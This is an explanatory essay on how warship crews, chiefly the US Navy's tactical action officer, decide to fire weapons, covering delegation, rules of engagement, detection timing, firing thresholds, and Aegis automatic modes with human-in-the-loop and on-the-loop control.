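# Human Decisions and Machine Recommendations in Naval Weapons Control: The Tactical Action Officer, Stress and Training

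## Who decides to fire a warship's weapons?

A warship's captain has the authority to fire its weapons. No captain can stay awake and informed around the clock, so in the US Navy, as in many others, the captain delegates part of that authority to a watch officer, whom the US Navy calls the tactical action officer (TAO). The TAO works in the combat information center (CIC), a darkened room full of displays. Acting on the captain's behalf, the TAO judges whether an approaching aircraft, boat or missile is a threat, moves the ship to meet it and, within limits the captain sets, gives the order to fire.

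Computers do much of the work that leads up to the order to fire. Aegis, the US Navy's main combat system, links radar, computers and missiles, records every contact and can fire by itself in some modes. The tactical action officer (TAO) therefore decides largely from what a machine displays, often within minutes or seconds. Two disasters in the Persian Gulf made the difficulty of these decisions widely known. In 1987 the frigate *Stark* failed to defend itself against an Iraqi air attack that killed 37 of its sailors, and in 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Those events prompted much of the later research on stress, training and automation in naval combat, and much of the argument over whether a ship should ever fire on a machine's recommendation alone.

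### How the post arose

Until the Second World War, a captain fought from the bridge. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article explaining naval command to the Australian Army, describes how the captain worked and ate there, slept in a cabin a few metres away, and could be on hand for every decision because tactical situations developed slowly. Radar produced more information than anyone could plot and combine on a bridge in time to use it, so the US Navy set up a separate room, the combat information center (CIC), where sailors merged radar, sonar and other reports into one picture. The CIC came into common use in American ships during the Eastern Solomons campaign of 1942, and Allied navies adopted it later in the war. The British and Australians call it the operations room.

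Aircraft and guided weapons then shortened the time captains had to decide. An incoming missile could get miles closer during a few extra seconds of thought, so captains began to delegate decisions, mostly about weapons, to officers who were always present.

The practice is older than the title of TAO, whose exact starting date is uncertain. The post existed by July 1974, when a naval reserve lieutenant wrote in the US Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings* that destroyers and destroyer escorts had a TAO, and complained that the Navy lacked a proper programme for developing such officers. The letter appears in *Comment and Discussion*, on the same pages as Fajans (1974). The Royal Navy's equivalent, the principal warfare officer, is about the same age. Meyer (2023), in *A Danish view on Warfare Organisation in ships of frigate size*, mentions that the British course for these officers marked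 its fiftieth year in 2022, so it began around 1972.

Both dates fall a few years after an Egyptian Styx missile sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967. CIMSEC's *The Politics of Naval Innovation* treats the loss as a turning point in the US Navy's interest in antiship missiles. It is plausible that the loss also led to the TAO, but this is an inference from the dates.

Britain's principal warfare officer does much the same job as the American tactical action officer, standing watch and using the ship's weapons and sensors to fight. The Royal Navy's *International Principal Warfare Officer (A)*, the version of its course open to foreign officers, prepares students to handle ships up to frigate size against simultaneous threats from the air, the surface and under water. Australia and Denmark also use the title "principal warfare officer".

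The US Navy has recently extended the title "tactical action officer" beyond the officer who controls a ship's missiles and guns. Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025) describe an "information warfare tactical action officer" in Carrier Strike Group Eight, who directs the watches for electronic warfare, communications and cyber defence across the group's ships. This officer stood watch in the Red Sea during the Houthi attacks.

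### The watch team

The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an information sheet for junior officers, divides the work of the combat information center into gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and passing on information. Most people in the room gather and process information, while the tactical action officer does the main evaluation.

Information reaches the tactical action officer (TAO) through a short chain of people. Operators watch the air and surface radars and enter what they find, and an identification operator works out what each contact probably is. In the arrangement on the U.S. Navy sheet, these operators answer to a tracking supervisor, who answers to a weapons coordinator, who links the TAO to the missile and gun crews. An electronic warfare supervisor runs the receivers that pick up other people's radars and must make sure the TAO hears of any threatening signal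 at once. When the TAO decides to engage, the weapons coordinator passes on the order and an operator at a console carries it out.

Job titles vary with the type of ship and the decade. On Aegis ships, the air warfare coordinator is the officer between the TAO and the air-defence consoles, and manages the whole air picture and recommends which contacts to engage. An identification supervisor checks radio identification signals, compares contacts with airline routes and schedules, and proposes an identity for each. A missile system supervisor performs the final console steps to launch a missile. During an engagement, the TAO hears these people over a headset, several at a time.

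The TAO answers directly to the captain for the defence of the ship. The U.S. Navy's standard organization manual (2012) also requires the TAO to keep the captain fully informed of the tactical picture and to report any potential combat threat immediately. The officer of the deck stands on the bridge and is in charge of the ship's safe navigation. If the captain has authorized it, the TAO can direct the officer of the deck to turn or change speed in order to fight.

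A TAO is not always on watch. In ordinary peacetime cruising, which the Navy calls Condition IV, nobody mans the weapons, and a more junior watch officer runs the CIC. Under Condition III, enough people are on watch to operate some of the weapons for long periods and to meet a sudden attack while everyone else runs to their stations. Under Condition I, or general quarters, the crew mans every station. The TAO takes charge of the CIC in wartime steaming and at general quarters. A drawback of this scheme is that whoever is on watch under the lower condition has to handle the first minutes of a surprise attack.

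### Tracks and identification

A track is the combat system's record of one contact, with its number, position, course, speed, height and assigned identity. The team discusses tracks, and the TAO finally shoots at one. *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, part of a Navy manual for the sailors who maintain and operate weapon-control radars, uses an imaginary case to show how a track begins. A cruiser is about 300 nautical miles off the coast of a hostile "Nation Q" at two in the morning, and the TAO has the watch. A receiver picks up a radar signal from the direction of the coast, and a computer compares it with a library of known radars. The crew now has a direction and a likely type of transmitter, but no distance. The TAO notifies the captain anyway. Moments later the long-range search radar detects a faint return at the limit of its range, and the two pieces of evidence together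 give the contact a position. That radar measures only direction and distance, so another radar has to measure the height.

Radio data links carry the information to the other ships in the group so that everyone works from the same picture, but they spread mistakes just as efficiently.

A track's identity is a judgment, unlike its position, speed and height, which are measured. A person, or a rule the crew has entered into the computer in advance, labels the track as unknown, friendly, neutral, suspect or hostile, and the matching symbol appears on every console. The symbol looks as reliable as the measurements beside it, although the evidence for the label may be weak.

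Much of that evidence comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which the ship transmits a coded question and a transponder on the aircraft automatically replies with a code. Some of its modes are military, including an encrypted one that only an aircraft with the current key can answer correctly. Air traffic controllers use another mode for both civil and military aircraft, and a further mode reports the aircraft's height.

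IFF is much better at confirming friends than at identifying enemies. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves little, because a transponder may be broken or switched off, and a neutral aircraft may not carry one. A reply in the civil mode doesn't prove that an aircraft is an airliner either, since military aircraft routinely use that mode. The identification supervisor therefore has to weigh IFF against other clues: whether the contact is on an air route, whether it is climbing or descending, what radar it is using, and whether it answers radio warnings.

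### What the captain delegates

Weapons release authority is the power to order a weapon fired. According to the U.S. Navy sheet, the captain designates every qualified tactical action officer (TAO) in writing and will "usually" grant this authority too. The TAO course took about three months when *Designing and Implementing Intelligent Tutoring Instruction for Tactical Action Officers* (Stottler, Davis and colleagues, 2007) described it, but an officer who completes it still cannot order a weapon fired until their captain grants that authority.

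Few people on a warship have the authority to order its weapons fired. For *A Ship's TAO*, Wingert (1997) interviewed two of the four tactical action officers (TAOs) on the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*, and one explained that only the captain and the TAO had this authority. The specialists around them, who may understand a given missile far better, could recommend an action or carry it out but could not order it.

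How far the delegation goes depends on the captain's instructions, known as battle orders. Instructors at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School, or SWOS, recalled that in the late 1980s some captains had no battle orders, some had a single page of philosophy, and others had written something close to a book. After the attack on the *Stark*, the Navy directed captains to draft battle orders in a common format.

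When the captain is in the room or listening on a circuit, the TAO announces an intention and goes ahead unless the captain objects. Australians call this form of delegation command by veto, and Americans call it command by negation. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* ties the method mainly to defensive and routine actions with preplanned responses, because defenders, unlike most attackers, have no time to ask permission. The method also depends on the captain and the delegate sharing the same understanding of the situation. This seems to me its weak point, since the TAO can't tell from silence whether the captain agrees or has lost track of what is happening. Some automatic modes of Aegis work similarly, firing unless a person intervenes.

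In the Australian navy, the captain never delegates the use of strike weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile, which attacks targets on land chosen by a higher headquarters. But the captain's delegate may always use force in self-defence, and the navy expects the delegate to do so first and report to the captain afterwards.

American practice gives the TAO similar discretion when the captain is away from the CIC. According to Wingert, the TAO can use the weapons if the threat is imminent and the captain can't be reached. As another check, the U.S. Navy manual allows the executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, to direct the TAO in an emergency when the captain is not present. The executive officer must also relieve the TAO if that seems necessary, and promptly tell the captain.

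US Navy Regulations describe a commanding officer's responsibility as absolute and state that delegating authority does not relieve the captain of it. This applies even when the captain is asleep, which can look harsh, but the captain qualified the TAO, wrote the battle orders and decided how much authority to delegate, and those choices affect what the TAO does. A TAO who acts carelessly or disobeys orders can also be disciplined.

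### When the ship may use force

An officer who has the authority to fire cannot always do so lawfully. Rules of engagement are orders from higher command that state when, and against whom, the ship may use force. They differ by region and mission, and the TAO has to know the ones in effect.

Under the standing American rules, a captain has both the right and the obligation to defend the ship against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others whom those forces have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them, so a captain need not wait for the other side to shoot first. In a war, the government may also declare an enemy's forces hostile, and a ship may then attack them once it has identified them, whatever they are doing.

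A hostile act, such as a missile launch, is usually obvious, but hostile intent has to be inferred from behaviour, and each sign of it has innocent explanations. An aircraft that flies straight at a warship and ignores radio warnings may be attacking, or it may be an airliner on its normal route whose pilots are listening to another frequency. The crew's general state of alert doesn't settle the question either. In the Nation Q scenario, the group commander has set warning status yellow, which means that hostilities are probable that day, not that any particular track is hostile.

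### The duty to object

Because so much depends on one officer's reading of uncertain evidence, the US Navy requires anyone on watch who sees an error or doubts an order to tell the person in charge, and to persist if there is no response. The Navy calls this "forceful backup". For example, if the TAO says a track is diving but an operator's display shows it climbing, the operator should say so and keep saying so until the TAO acknowledges it.

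Under the U.S. Navy manual, if the TAO directs a manoeuvre that the officer of the deck believes could put the ship in immediate danger, such as running aground or colliding, the officer of the deck "shall decline such direction" and tell the captain at once. The manual's passage on the TAO has no matching instruction for a console operator who doubts an order to fire. Any sailor must refuse a plainly unlawful order, but an order based on an honest mistake about a track rarely looks unlawful to the operator at the next console. In practice, any objection has to come from someone junior, over a crowded voice circuit, in the few seconds before the missile launches.

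## How much time and certainty does a decision to shoot need?

As a contact approaches a warship, the crew usually becomes surer of what it is but has less time to stop it. The TAO can make a mistake by firing early on limited evidence or by waiting for better evidence. Naval manuals call the process the detect-to-engage sequence: detect the contact, track it, identify it, judge its intent, warn it, assign a weapon, fire, and assess the result. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* looks for uses of artificial intelligence in a very similar list of steps. In practice, crews overlap and repeat the steps, and an early mistake can carry through to the order to fire.

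### From detection to assessment

A detection may or may not be a real object. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers*, Ziezulewicz (2025) interviewed a former destroyer captain who described "leaders", long lines on the radar display that look like something racing towards the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. Aegis removes some of this clutter and operators delete more. The captain warned that operators do this so routinely that they "could end up dropping a missile".

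The combat system joins successive detections into a track, which it uses to work out the contact's course and speed and can use to predict where it will be. This is harder when objects fly close together or manoeuvre unpredictably, or when measurements are infrequent or inaccurate (Bath, 2020, *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*). If a drone and a friendly jet are on the same bearing and at the same range, the radar or the operators may swap their tracks, and the jet then carries the drone's label. Crews also mix up tracks when they talk. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993, *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*) ran simulated air-defence scenarios for the US Navy's TADMUS research programme. In one, team members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number instead of a hostile one's.

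Crews have to distinguish attackers from airliners, friendly aircraft and debris. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile from Yemen is easy to recognise by its speed and origin, but that drones "just act like airplanes". One ship can also force a wrong identity onto a track across the data link, even when another ship's crew disagrees.

After identifying a contact, the TAO still has to judge what it is about to do. In FAS's *Chapter 1 Introduction*, a naval weapons course text with a scenario much like Nation Q's, the enemy aircraft's radar switches from searching to tracking a single target. The TAO takes this as a sign of an imminent missile launch, and so of hostile intent. Most evidence of intent is less clear. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise studies of experienced Aegis personnel, who drew on 18 cues but typically used 6 to 13 for any one aircraft.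 The most important cues were the aircraft's origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from an air lane and its radar emissions.

The participants began with a guess about the type of aircraft and checked the cues against it. The researchers found no evidence that participants dropped this guess when the data conflicted with it. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, participants explained the data in a way that fit the guess. An officer's steady opinion of a track may therefore show only that the officer formed it early.

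Warnings can produce new evidence. A pilot who turns away after a radio call tells the crew a good deal, but one who flies on may not have realised that the call was meant for them. Hutchins and Kowalski list other ways to make a contact reveal its intent: launching decoys, firing a flare near an aircraft or a warning shot near a boat, pointing a fire-control radar at the contact, or turning the ship to see whether the contact turns too. Only one of their teams tried turning the ship. Some of these actions are risky, since a nervous pilot might mistake the fire-control radar for the start of an attack.

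The crew needs a more precise track to assign a weapon than to watch a contact, and getting one takes more of the radar's time. The system predicts where an interceptor could meet the target, and the choice of weapon depends on which weapons are likely to work and how many of each are left. Jamming and decoys can defeat a missile without destroying anything, so using them on a contact that turns out to be harmless does far less harm than firing an interceptor.

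After firing, the crew has to find out whether the weapon worked. In the course text, the radar follows the aircraft as it falls into the sea, and the aircraft's transmissions stop. But transmissions can also stop because a pilot has switched off a radar, and falling debris can look like a surviving target. The crew may also learn that the shot was a mistake. When the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser's second missile narrowly missed another jet.

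Most of the errors in the TADMUS sessions came well before anyone fired. Observers counted 148 errors across ten teams, including 33 cases of losing the tactical picture, 21 of failing to act on messages within the team and 15 of being slow to detect or respond to a contact of interest. These were pilot sessions, and the researchers thought that the artificial laboratory and unfamiliar workstations caused some of the errors. But real conditions are no simpler. The researchers put the usual number of background contacts in the Persian Gulf at 120 to 180.

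### A time budget for a sea-skimming missile

A missile flying just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. The distance at which a radar can first see it depends on the height of both. RF Essentials gives the standard formula, which treats the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is because the atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downwards. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, it simplifies to:

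distance ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar at 16 metres and a missile at 4 metres, this gives 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 82 seconds.

The crew can't use all 82 seconds to decide, because an interceptor takes time to prepare, launch and reach its target. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, use a reaction time of 10 seconds in a worked example, and the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) assumes 8 seconds for a hypothetical missile system. The budget below uses 10 seconds and an interceptor that averages 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. It also assumes that the captain wants the first interception at least 10 kilometres away, to leave time for a second attempt.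 All these inputs are illustrative.

| Seconds since the missile appeared | Missile's distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.7 km | The missile comes over the horizon |
| 25 | 17.3 km | Last moment to decide to fire |
| 35 | 14.3 km | The first interceptor leaves the ship |
| 49 | 10.0 km | First interception |
| 59 | 7.0 km | A second interceptor leaves if the first missed |
| 66 | 4.9 km | Second interception |
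| 82 | 0 km | Impact |

The team has about 25 seconds to detect, track and identify the missile and order the shot. That is enough for one considered decision and then a hurried one about whether to fire again. This estimate is optimistic, because the radar needs time to build a track and the interceptor needs time to accelerate. A third attempt would have to stop the missile less than 2 kilometres away, where the ship depends on its guns.

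If the missile flies twice as fast, it arrives in 41 seconds, leaving almost no time to decide. The captain must then give up the second attempt or arrange the response in advance. A taller mast helps only to a limited extent, because the radar horizon grows with the square root of the height. RF Essentials calculates 31.8 kilometres for a radar at 30 metres and a missile at 5 metres, which adds about 24 seconds at the slower speed. A better-placed aircraft or ship can give much earlier warning over the data link.

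Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer *Mason* described similar limits in the Red Sea. He told *60 Minutes* that the crew could see a Houthi ballistic missile one to two minutes away, which left the captain 9 to 15 seconds to decide (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Ballistic missiles come from high above, so the horizon matters less, but they travel at about five times the speed of sound. The programme also reported that another destroyer had used its last-resort gun to stop a cruise missile a mile away. At 300 metres per second, that missile would have been about five seconds from impact.

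An aircraft taking off from a coastal airport gives the crew much longer. Suppose the airport is 90 kilometres away and the aircraft flies towards the ship at an average of 150 metres per second. It would take ten minutes to arrive, and the same radar could detect it once it climbed above about 320 metres. The crew could check its flight path against the air lanes, question its transponder several times and send repeated warnings. Iran Air Flight 655, which the *Vincennes* shot down, was a contact of this kind. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that it took off at 10:17 in the morning and transmitted a civil code continuously.

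The crew can't use all ten minutes either, because an attacker with a missile only has to come within range of the ship. If the crew fears a missile with a range of 50 kilometres, it has to decide in about four and a half minutes. Time is still short, but interpreting conflicting evidence is now the harder problem.

### The threshold for firing

A TAO can err by shooting at something harmless, as the *Vincennes* did, or by failing to shoot at an attacker, as happened on the *Stark*. Both errors still occur outside naval combat. *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz Due To Friendly Fire* (Lee, 2026) reports a preliminary military assessment that one US aircraft downed a US F-16 there in December 2026. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) describes preliminary reports suggesting that the defenders of a US base in Jordan may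 have mistaken the enemy drone that struck it in January 2024 for a returning American one.

Decision theory offers a simple way to weigh these errors. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, Cf the cost of a wrongful shot and Cm the cost of a missed attacker. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cf, because it is a mistake only if the contact is harmless. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × Cm. Firing is the cheaper choice when:

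p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The worse a missed attacker is by comparison, the less certain the TAO needs to be.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that among contacts like this one there is 1 attacker for every 99 airliners. The crew then observes behaviour that is 20 times more likely from an attacker than from an airliner, such as a particular flight path combined with radio silence. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 99, so the probability that the contact is hostile is 20/119, or about 17%. Despite this strong evidence of an attack, the contact is still probably an airliner, because airliners are so much more common.

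If missing an attacker and firing wrongly are equally bad, the TAO holds fire. If missing an attacker is ten times as bad, the threshold for firing falls to 1/11, or about 9%, and the TAO fires. If the crew instead waits a little, it may see another, independent sign, such as a steady climb, that is five times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker. The odds that the aircraft is an attacker then fall to 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. That is below the threshold, so the TAO should hold fire.

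Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, applies this reasoning to the labels a combat system gives its tracks. Ralston ranks every combination of sensor readings by how much more likely an enemy is to produce it than a friend, then chooses how far down the list to declare contacts hostile. A crew that already uses its sensors as well as possible can catch more attackers only by risking shots at more friends. Better evidence can reduce both missed attackers and wrongful shots. In Ralston's invented figures, 90% of enemies and 40% of friends fail to answer an IFF question, so silence is only 2.25 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend.

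### When waiting is worth it

Waiting can improve the evidence, but it may also use up a chance to intercept. In an example with 119 contacts like the one above, 20 are attackers and 99 are airliners, and a missed attacker still counts as much as ten wrongful shots. Each interceptor stops an attacker 80% of the time. If the ship fires at once, it has time for two attempts, and 4% of attackers get through. If it waits, it has time for only one, and 20% of the attackers it fires at get through. The crew is waiting for a sign shown by half of airliners and a tenth of attackers, and it holds fire on any contact that shows it.

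| Policy | Airliners fired at | Attackers that get through | Total cost, in wrongful shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | 99 | 0.8 | 107 |
| Wait, then fire unless the sign appears | 49.5 | 5.6 | 105.5 |
| Never fire | 0 | 20 | 200 |

Firing at once and waiting score almost the same by this measure, although waiting spares half the airliners and lets through seven times as many attackers. Small changes in the assumptions would change which is better. If the attack is already certain, waiting helps much less and does more harm. Bath gives a formula for the chance of stopping every missile in a raid, assuming independent attempts. Against five missiles, with the same 80% interceptors, one attempt at each missile stops the whole raid 33% of the time, and two attempts at each stop it 82% of the time.

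### Where the formula falls short

No TAO works out these percentages in the combat information center. Air-defence officers told Liebhaber and Feher that they would rather not see a threat rating as a number, because a number looks more precise than the judgment behind it. The formula is more useful for showing what a decision depends on, which also makes its weak points easier to see.

A TAO can easily count the same evidence twice. If another ship reports a contact as hostile because of the same signal that the TAO's own crew received, the report adds no new evidence. A TAO who treats it as a second, independent sign that is 20 times more likely to come from an attacker than from a non-attacker would wrongly raise the probability that the contact is an attacker from 17% to 80%. Ralston warns that reports from a command network may repeat earlier sightings and electronic checks in this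 way.

The base rate, meaning the share of such contacts that are hostile, is often a guess. With the same evidence, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about a 2% probability that the contact is hostile, and a base rate of 1 in 20 gives about 51%. A display that shows only "17%" doesn't reveal whether the figure rests on years of traffic records or on a guess. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, argues that an automated system should display ignorance as well as uncertainty to its users.

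In the *Gettysburg* case, a wrong base rate combined with a hidden fault. People on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so anything still flying looked like an enemy. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the watch didn't know the IFF system was failing, which made a missing reply nearly worthless as evidence. The investigators still judged the shot wrong given all the information available to the captain. That standard seems right, since the captain and the team could have checked before firing whether all friendly aircraft had landed and whether the IFF system was working. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser among the causes.

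The consequences of firing or holding fire are also harder to weigh when a ship protects others. Most of the Houthi attacks in late 2023 and early 2024 were aimed at merchant ships, so an escort had to consider their crews as well as its own. It also had to judge contacts that might never fly towards it, so their course was weaker evidence of a threat. Correll (2023) reports in *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time this month* that the *Mason* shot down a drone heading towards it in December 2023, although officials were unsure whether the ship was the target. Firing a Standard missile, even at a hostile target, costs up to $4 million, according to CBS News in *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, and leaves the ship with fewer for the next attack.

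Many people would object to counting airline passengers and a warship's crew in the same sum. The sailors have accepted some risk of attack and the passengers have not, and killing people by mistake may be worse than failing to stop someone else from killing. Counting only lives can also give a disturbing result. If a missed attacker would kill all 5,000 people on an aircraft carrier and a wrongful shot would kill 290 on an airliner, the threshold is 290/5,290, or about 5.5%. The TAO would have to fire at a contact that was 94% likely to be the airliner.

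Ralston calls such costs subjective judgments by command authorities, and points out that existing rules already reflect views about the consequences of error. A defender of the formula can add that any rule for firing implies some ratio between the two costs, and that people can argue about the ratio only if someone states it. That is a good reason to state the ratio, but not to obey whatever threshold the formula produces. Commanders could also set a minimum probability for firing, for example by forbidding a shot at a possible airliner unless it is more likely than not to be an attacker, however much is at stake. Some attackers would get through under such a rule.

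## How much can the combat system do by itself, and what do the rules allow?

A captain can also build limits on firing into the combat system. The crew can give Aegis rules in advance, called doctrine statements, based on features such as a track's speed, height and identity. In some modes, Aegis fires at any track that meets these rules, so whoever writes one has to decide beforehand that any such track is dangerous enough to shoot.

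### How Aegis divides the work

The Aegis modes have various names in public accounts, but they fall into three broad types. Under manual control, operators choose the track, assign the weapon and order the launch, while the computer helps with tracking and aiming. In semi-automatic modes, the system prepares the engagement, but a person must approve the shot. In automatic modes, the system also launches the weapon unless a person stops it.

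*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) explains that the US Navy deliberately puts a human step before a missile launch. Crews write that step into their doctrine statements and back it up with the Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. Even then, Aegis can still track a contact and work out how to hit it, but it cannot launch a missile.

Montgomery, a US Navy commander, interviewed Aegis operators and heard two reasons for this caution. They thought the responsibility for deciding to kill belonged to a person, and properly to the captain. They also distrusted the system, because they didn't fully understand how their doctrine statements affected one another and knew that radar can show false contacts and miss real ones, especially near a coast. The radar's error rate is classified.

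### A doctrine statement at work

According to Montgomery, a doctrine statement can test a track's position, height, course, speed, assigned identity and IFF reply, how close it will pass to the ship, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. Crews write general statements and others for particular threats before a deployment, and should update them when the ship moves to a new region.

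The following statement is invented and much simpler than a real one:

> IF the track is in the air
> AND it is within 25 kilometres of the ship
> AND it is flying faster than 250 metres per second
> AND it is below 150 metres
> AND its course will take it within 3 kilometres of the ship
> AND it has sent no friendly military IFF reply
> AND its assigned identity is not "friendly"
> THEN engage it with a missile.

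Suppose an enemy missile, an airliner and a friendly jet come within range. The jet is returning low and fast with a broken transponder, and the crew has labelled it "unknown".

| Condition | Enemy missile | Airliner | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the air | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Within 25 km | Yes (24 km) | Yes (20 km) | Yes (24 km) |
| Faster than 250 m/s | Yes (300 m/s) | No (180 m/s) | Yes (260 m/s) |
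| Below 150 m | Yes (4 m) | No (3,000 m) | Yes (120 m) |
| Will pass within 3 km | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No friendly military IFF reply | Yes | Yes (civil reply only) | Yes (no reply) |
| Identity is not "friendly" | Yes (unknown) | Yes (neutral) | Yes (unknown) |
| **Result** | **Engage** | **Do not engage** | **Engage** |

The airliner meets five of the seven conditions, and only its speed and height protect it. Its "neutral" label does not protect it, because the statement excludes only friendly tracks. A more careful crew would exclude neutral tracks too.

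In the jet's case, the radar has measured everything correctly and the computer has applied the statement exactly as written. The error lies in the label and the missing IFF reply. An operator could also make the opposite mistake and label the enemy missile "friendly", in which case the computer would never engage it under this statement.

A crew might try to protect returning jets by adding a statement that labels any aircraft "friendly" if it approaches along an agreed corridor. That would protect a jet that kept to the corridor, but it would also protect an enemy missile that flew the same way. Each statement looks sensible alone, but two together can have effects like this, and with ten in force there are 45 pairs to check, which helps explain the operators' unease.

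These rules are at least predictable, and an investigator can work out afterwards why Aegis fired at the jet. In an April 2026 paper on autonomous weapons, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation contrasts the if-then code of Aegis with machine learning, whose decision rules come from training and are much harder to inspect.

### Deciding about a class of targets

People chose every number in the statement, loaded it, and turned the key that enabled the launchers. Automatic fire therefore still depends on human decisions, but people make them earlier, and about a kind of track rather than the specific track on the screen.

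Suppose the captain enables the statement at six in the morning, when the flight schedule shows no friendly aircraft returning at low level. At nine, a damaged jet comes back early. The captain's decision was reasonable given what the crew knew at six, but nobody has reconsidered it since. If a person had to approve each shot, the TAO could at least use whatever the crew had learned by nine.

The captain has to judge how many harmless things could match the statement while it is in force. The captain can lower that number by limiting the statement to one direction or disabling it whenever friendly aircraft are due, but each limit also leaves a gap for an attacker.

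The Phalanx, a rapid-firing close-in gun with its own radars, takes this automation furthest. The ship relies on it when missiles and decoys have failed. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the US Navy has used it since 1980 and that a person normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than a person can track and engage, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode. Horowitz sees human judgment in both the commander's decision to authorise the gun's use and the operator's decision to switch modes.

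Phalanx is the easiest case for automatic fire. A missile within the gun's reach is only seconds from impact, so there is little point in asking someone to approve the shot, and there are few harmless reasons to fly straight at a warship so close and so fast. Horowitz slightly overstates the system's record when he says that the Navy has used it safely for decades. During the Gulf War in 1991, the frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, in an automatic mode, fired at decoys that the battleship *Missouri* had launched, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*.

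### In the loop and on the loop

A combat system with a person in the loop fires only if that person approves each engagement, whereas a system with a person on the loop fires by itself unless the person watching stops it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an operator decides in time on 70% of the contacts that match a doctrine statement, and those decisions are always correct. Each of the two rows below describes 100 such contacts.

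| Contacts that match | Person in the loop | Person on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| War: 90 attackers, 10 harmless | 27 attackers go unengaged | 3 harmless contacts come under fire |
| Tense peace: 2 attackers, 98 harmless | 0.6 attackers go unengaged | 29.4 harmless contacts come under fire |

If a missed attacker is again counted as ten times as bad as a wrongful shot, the weighted error in the war is 270 for being in the loop and 3 for being on the loop. In the tense peace the figures are 6 and 29.4, so being in the loop is better there.

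The two arrangements give different results only when the operator is too late. The system then holds fire if the operator is in the loop and shoots if the operator is on the loop. Being on the loop is therefore better when the share of attackers among matching contacts is above Cf / (Cf + Cm), the threshold for firing from the previous section, which is about 9% in this example. A faster operator makes the choice matter less but doesn't change which arrangement is better. This assumes that people are equally alert in both roles, which is doubtful, since someone who only has to watch may pay less attention.

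The operator on the loop also needs enough time and information to use the veto. If Aegis takes ten seconds to prepare and launch a missile, the operator has ten seconds to notice the friendly jet's track, doubt the label and stop the engagement. Calling the aircraft carrier to ask whether a jet is due could easily take longer.

For a veto to be useful, the operator also needs information that the doctrine statement didn't test, such as a flight schedule, a radio call or a report from another ship. If the console shows only a fast, low, unknown track with no IFF reply, the operator is looking at the same data that triggered the statement and has no reason to disagree with the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that operators need to understand both the targeting system and the situation, and must be able to question what the machine produces.

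The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that the benefit of extra time levels off after about seven. The evidence comes partly from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who had less to take in than a crew with a hundred tracks. Five seconds would not have been enough to check the jet with the carrier. The proposal would change little on a warship because it excludes time-critical defensive systems.

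Waiting for approval can also be fatal. Montgomery opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer *Nitze* in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to require permission before firing, as is usual in peacetime, and missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit the ship before anyone can react. The story is not evidence, but the arithmetic supports the worry. Under the assumptions of the earlier time budget, a sea-skimming missile at that speed would arrive about 24 seconds after it came over the horizon. If the system took ten seconds to launch an interceptor automatically, the interceptor would meet the missile about 5.9 kilometres from the ship. A five-second wait for a person to approve the shot would cut that distance to 3.8 kilometres, and a ten-second wait would cut it to less than 2 kilometres.

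Montgomery concludes that policymakers have overestimated both the time available and the reliability of human judgment. The conclusion about time is convincing for very fast missiles but less so for an unidentified aircraft ten minutes away.

### What officers have said about the Red Sea

Officers who fought in the Red Sea from late 2023 have talked publicly about how little time they had, but have said much less about which modes they used. Horowitz reports that ships there used Phalanx against Houthi missiles, but does not say whether operators had switched it to automatic. The destroyer that stopped a cruise missile a mile away probably fired automatically, given the time available, but this is an inference.

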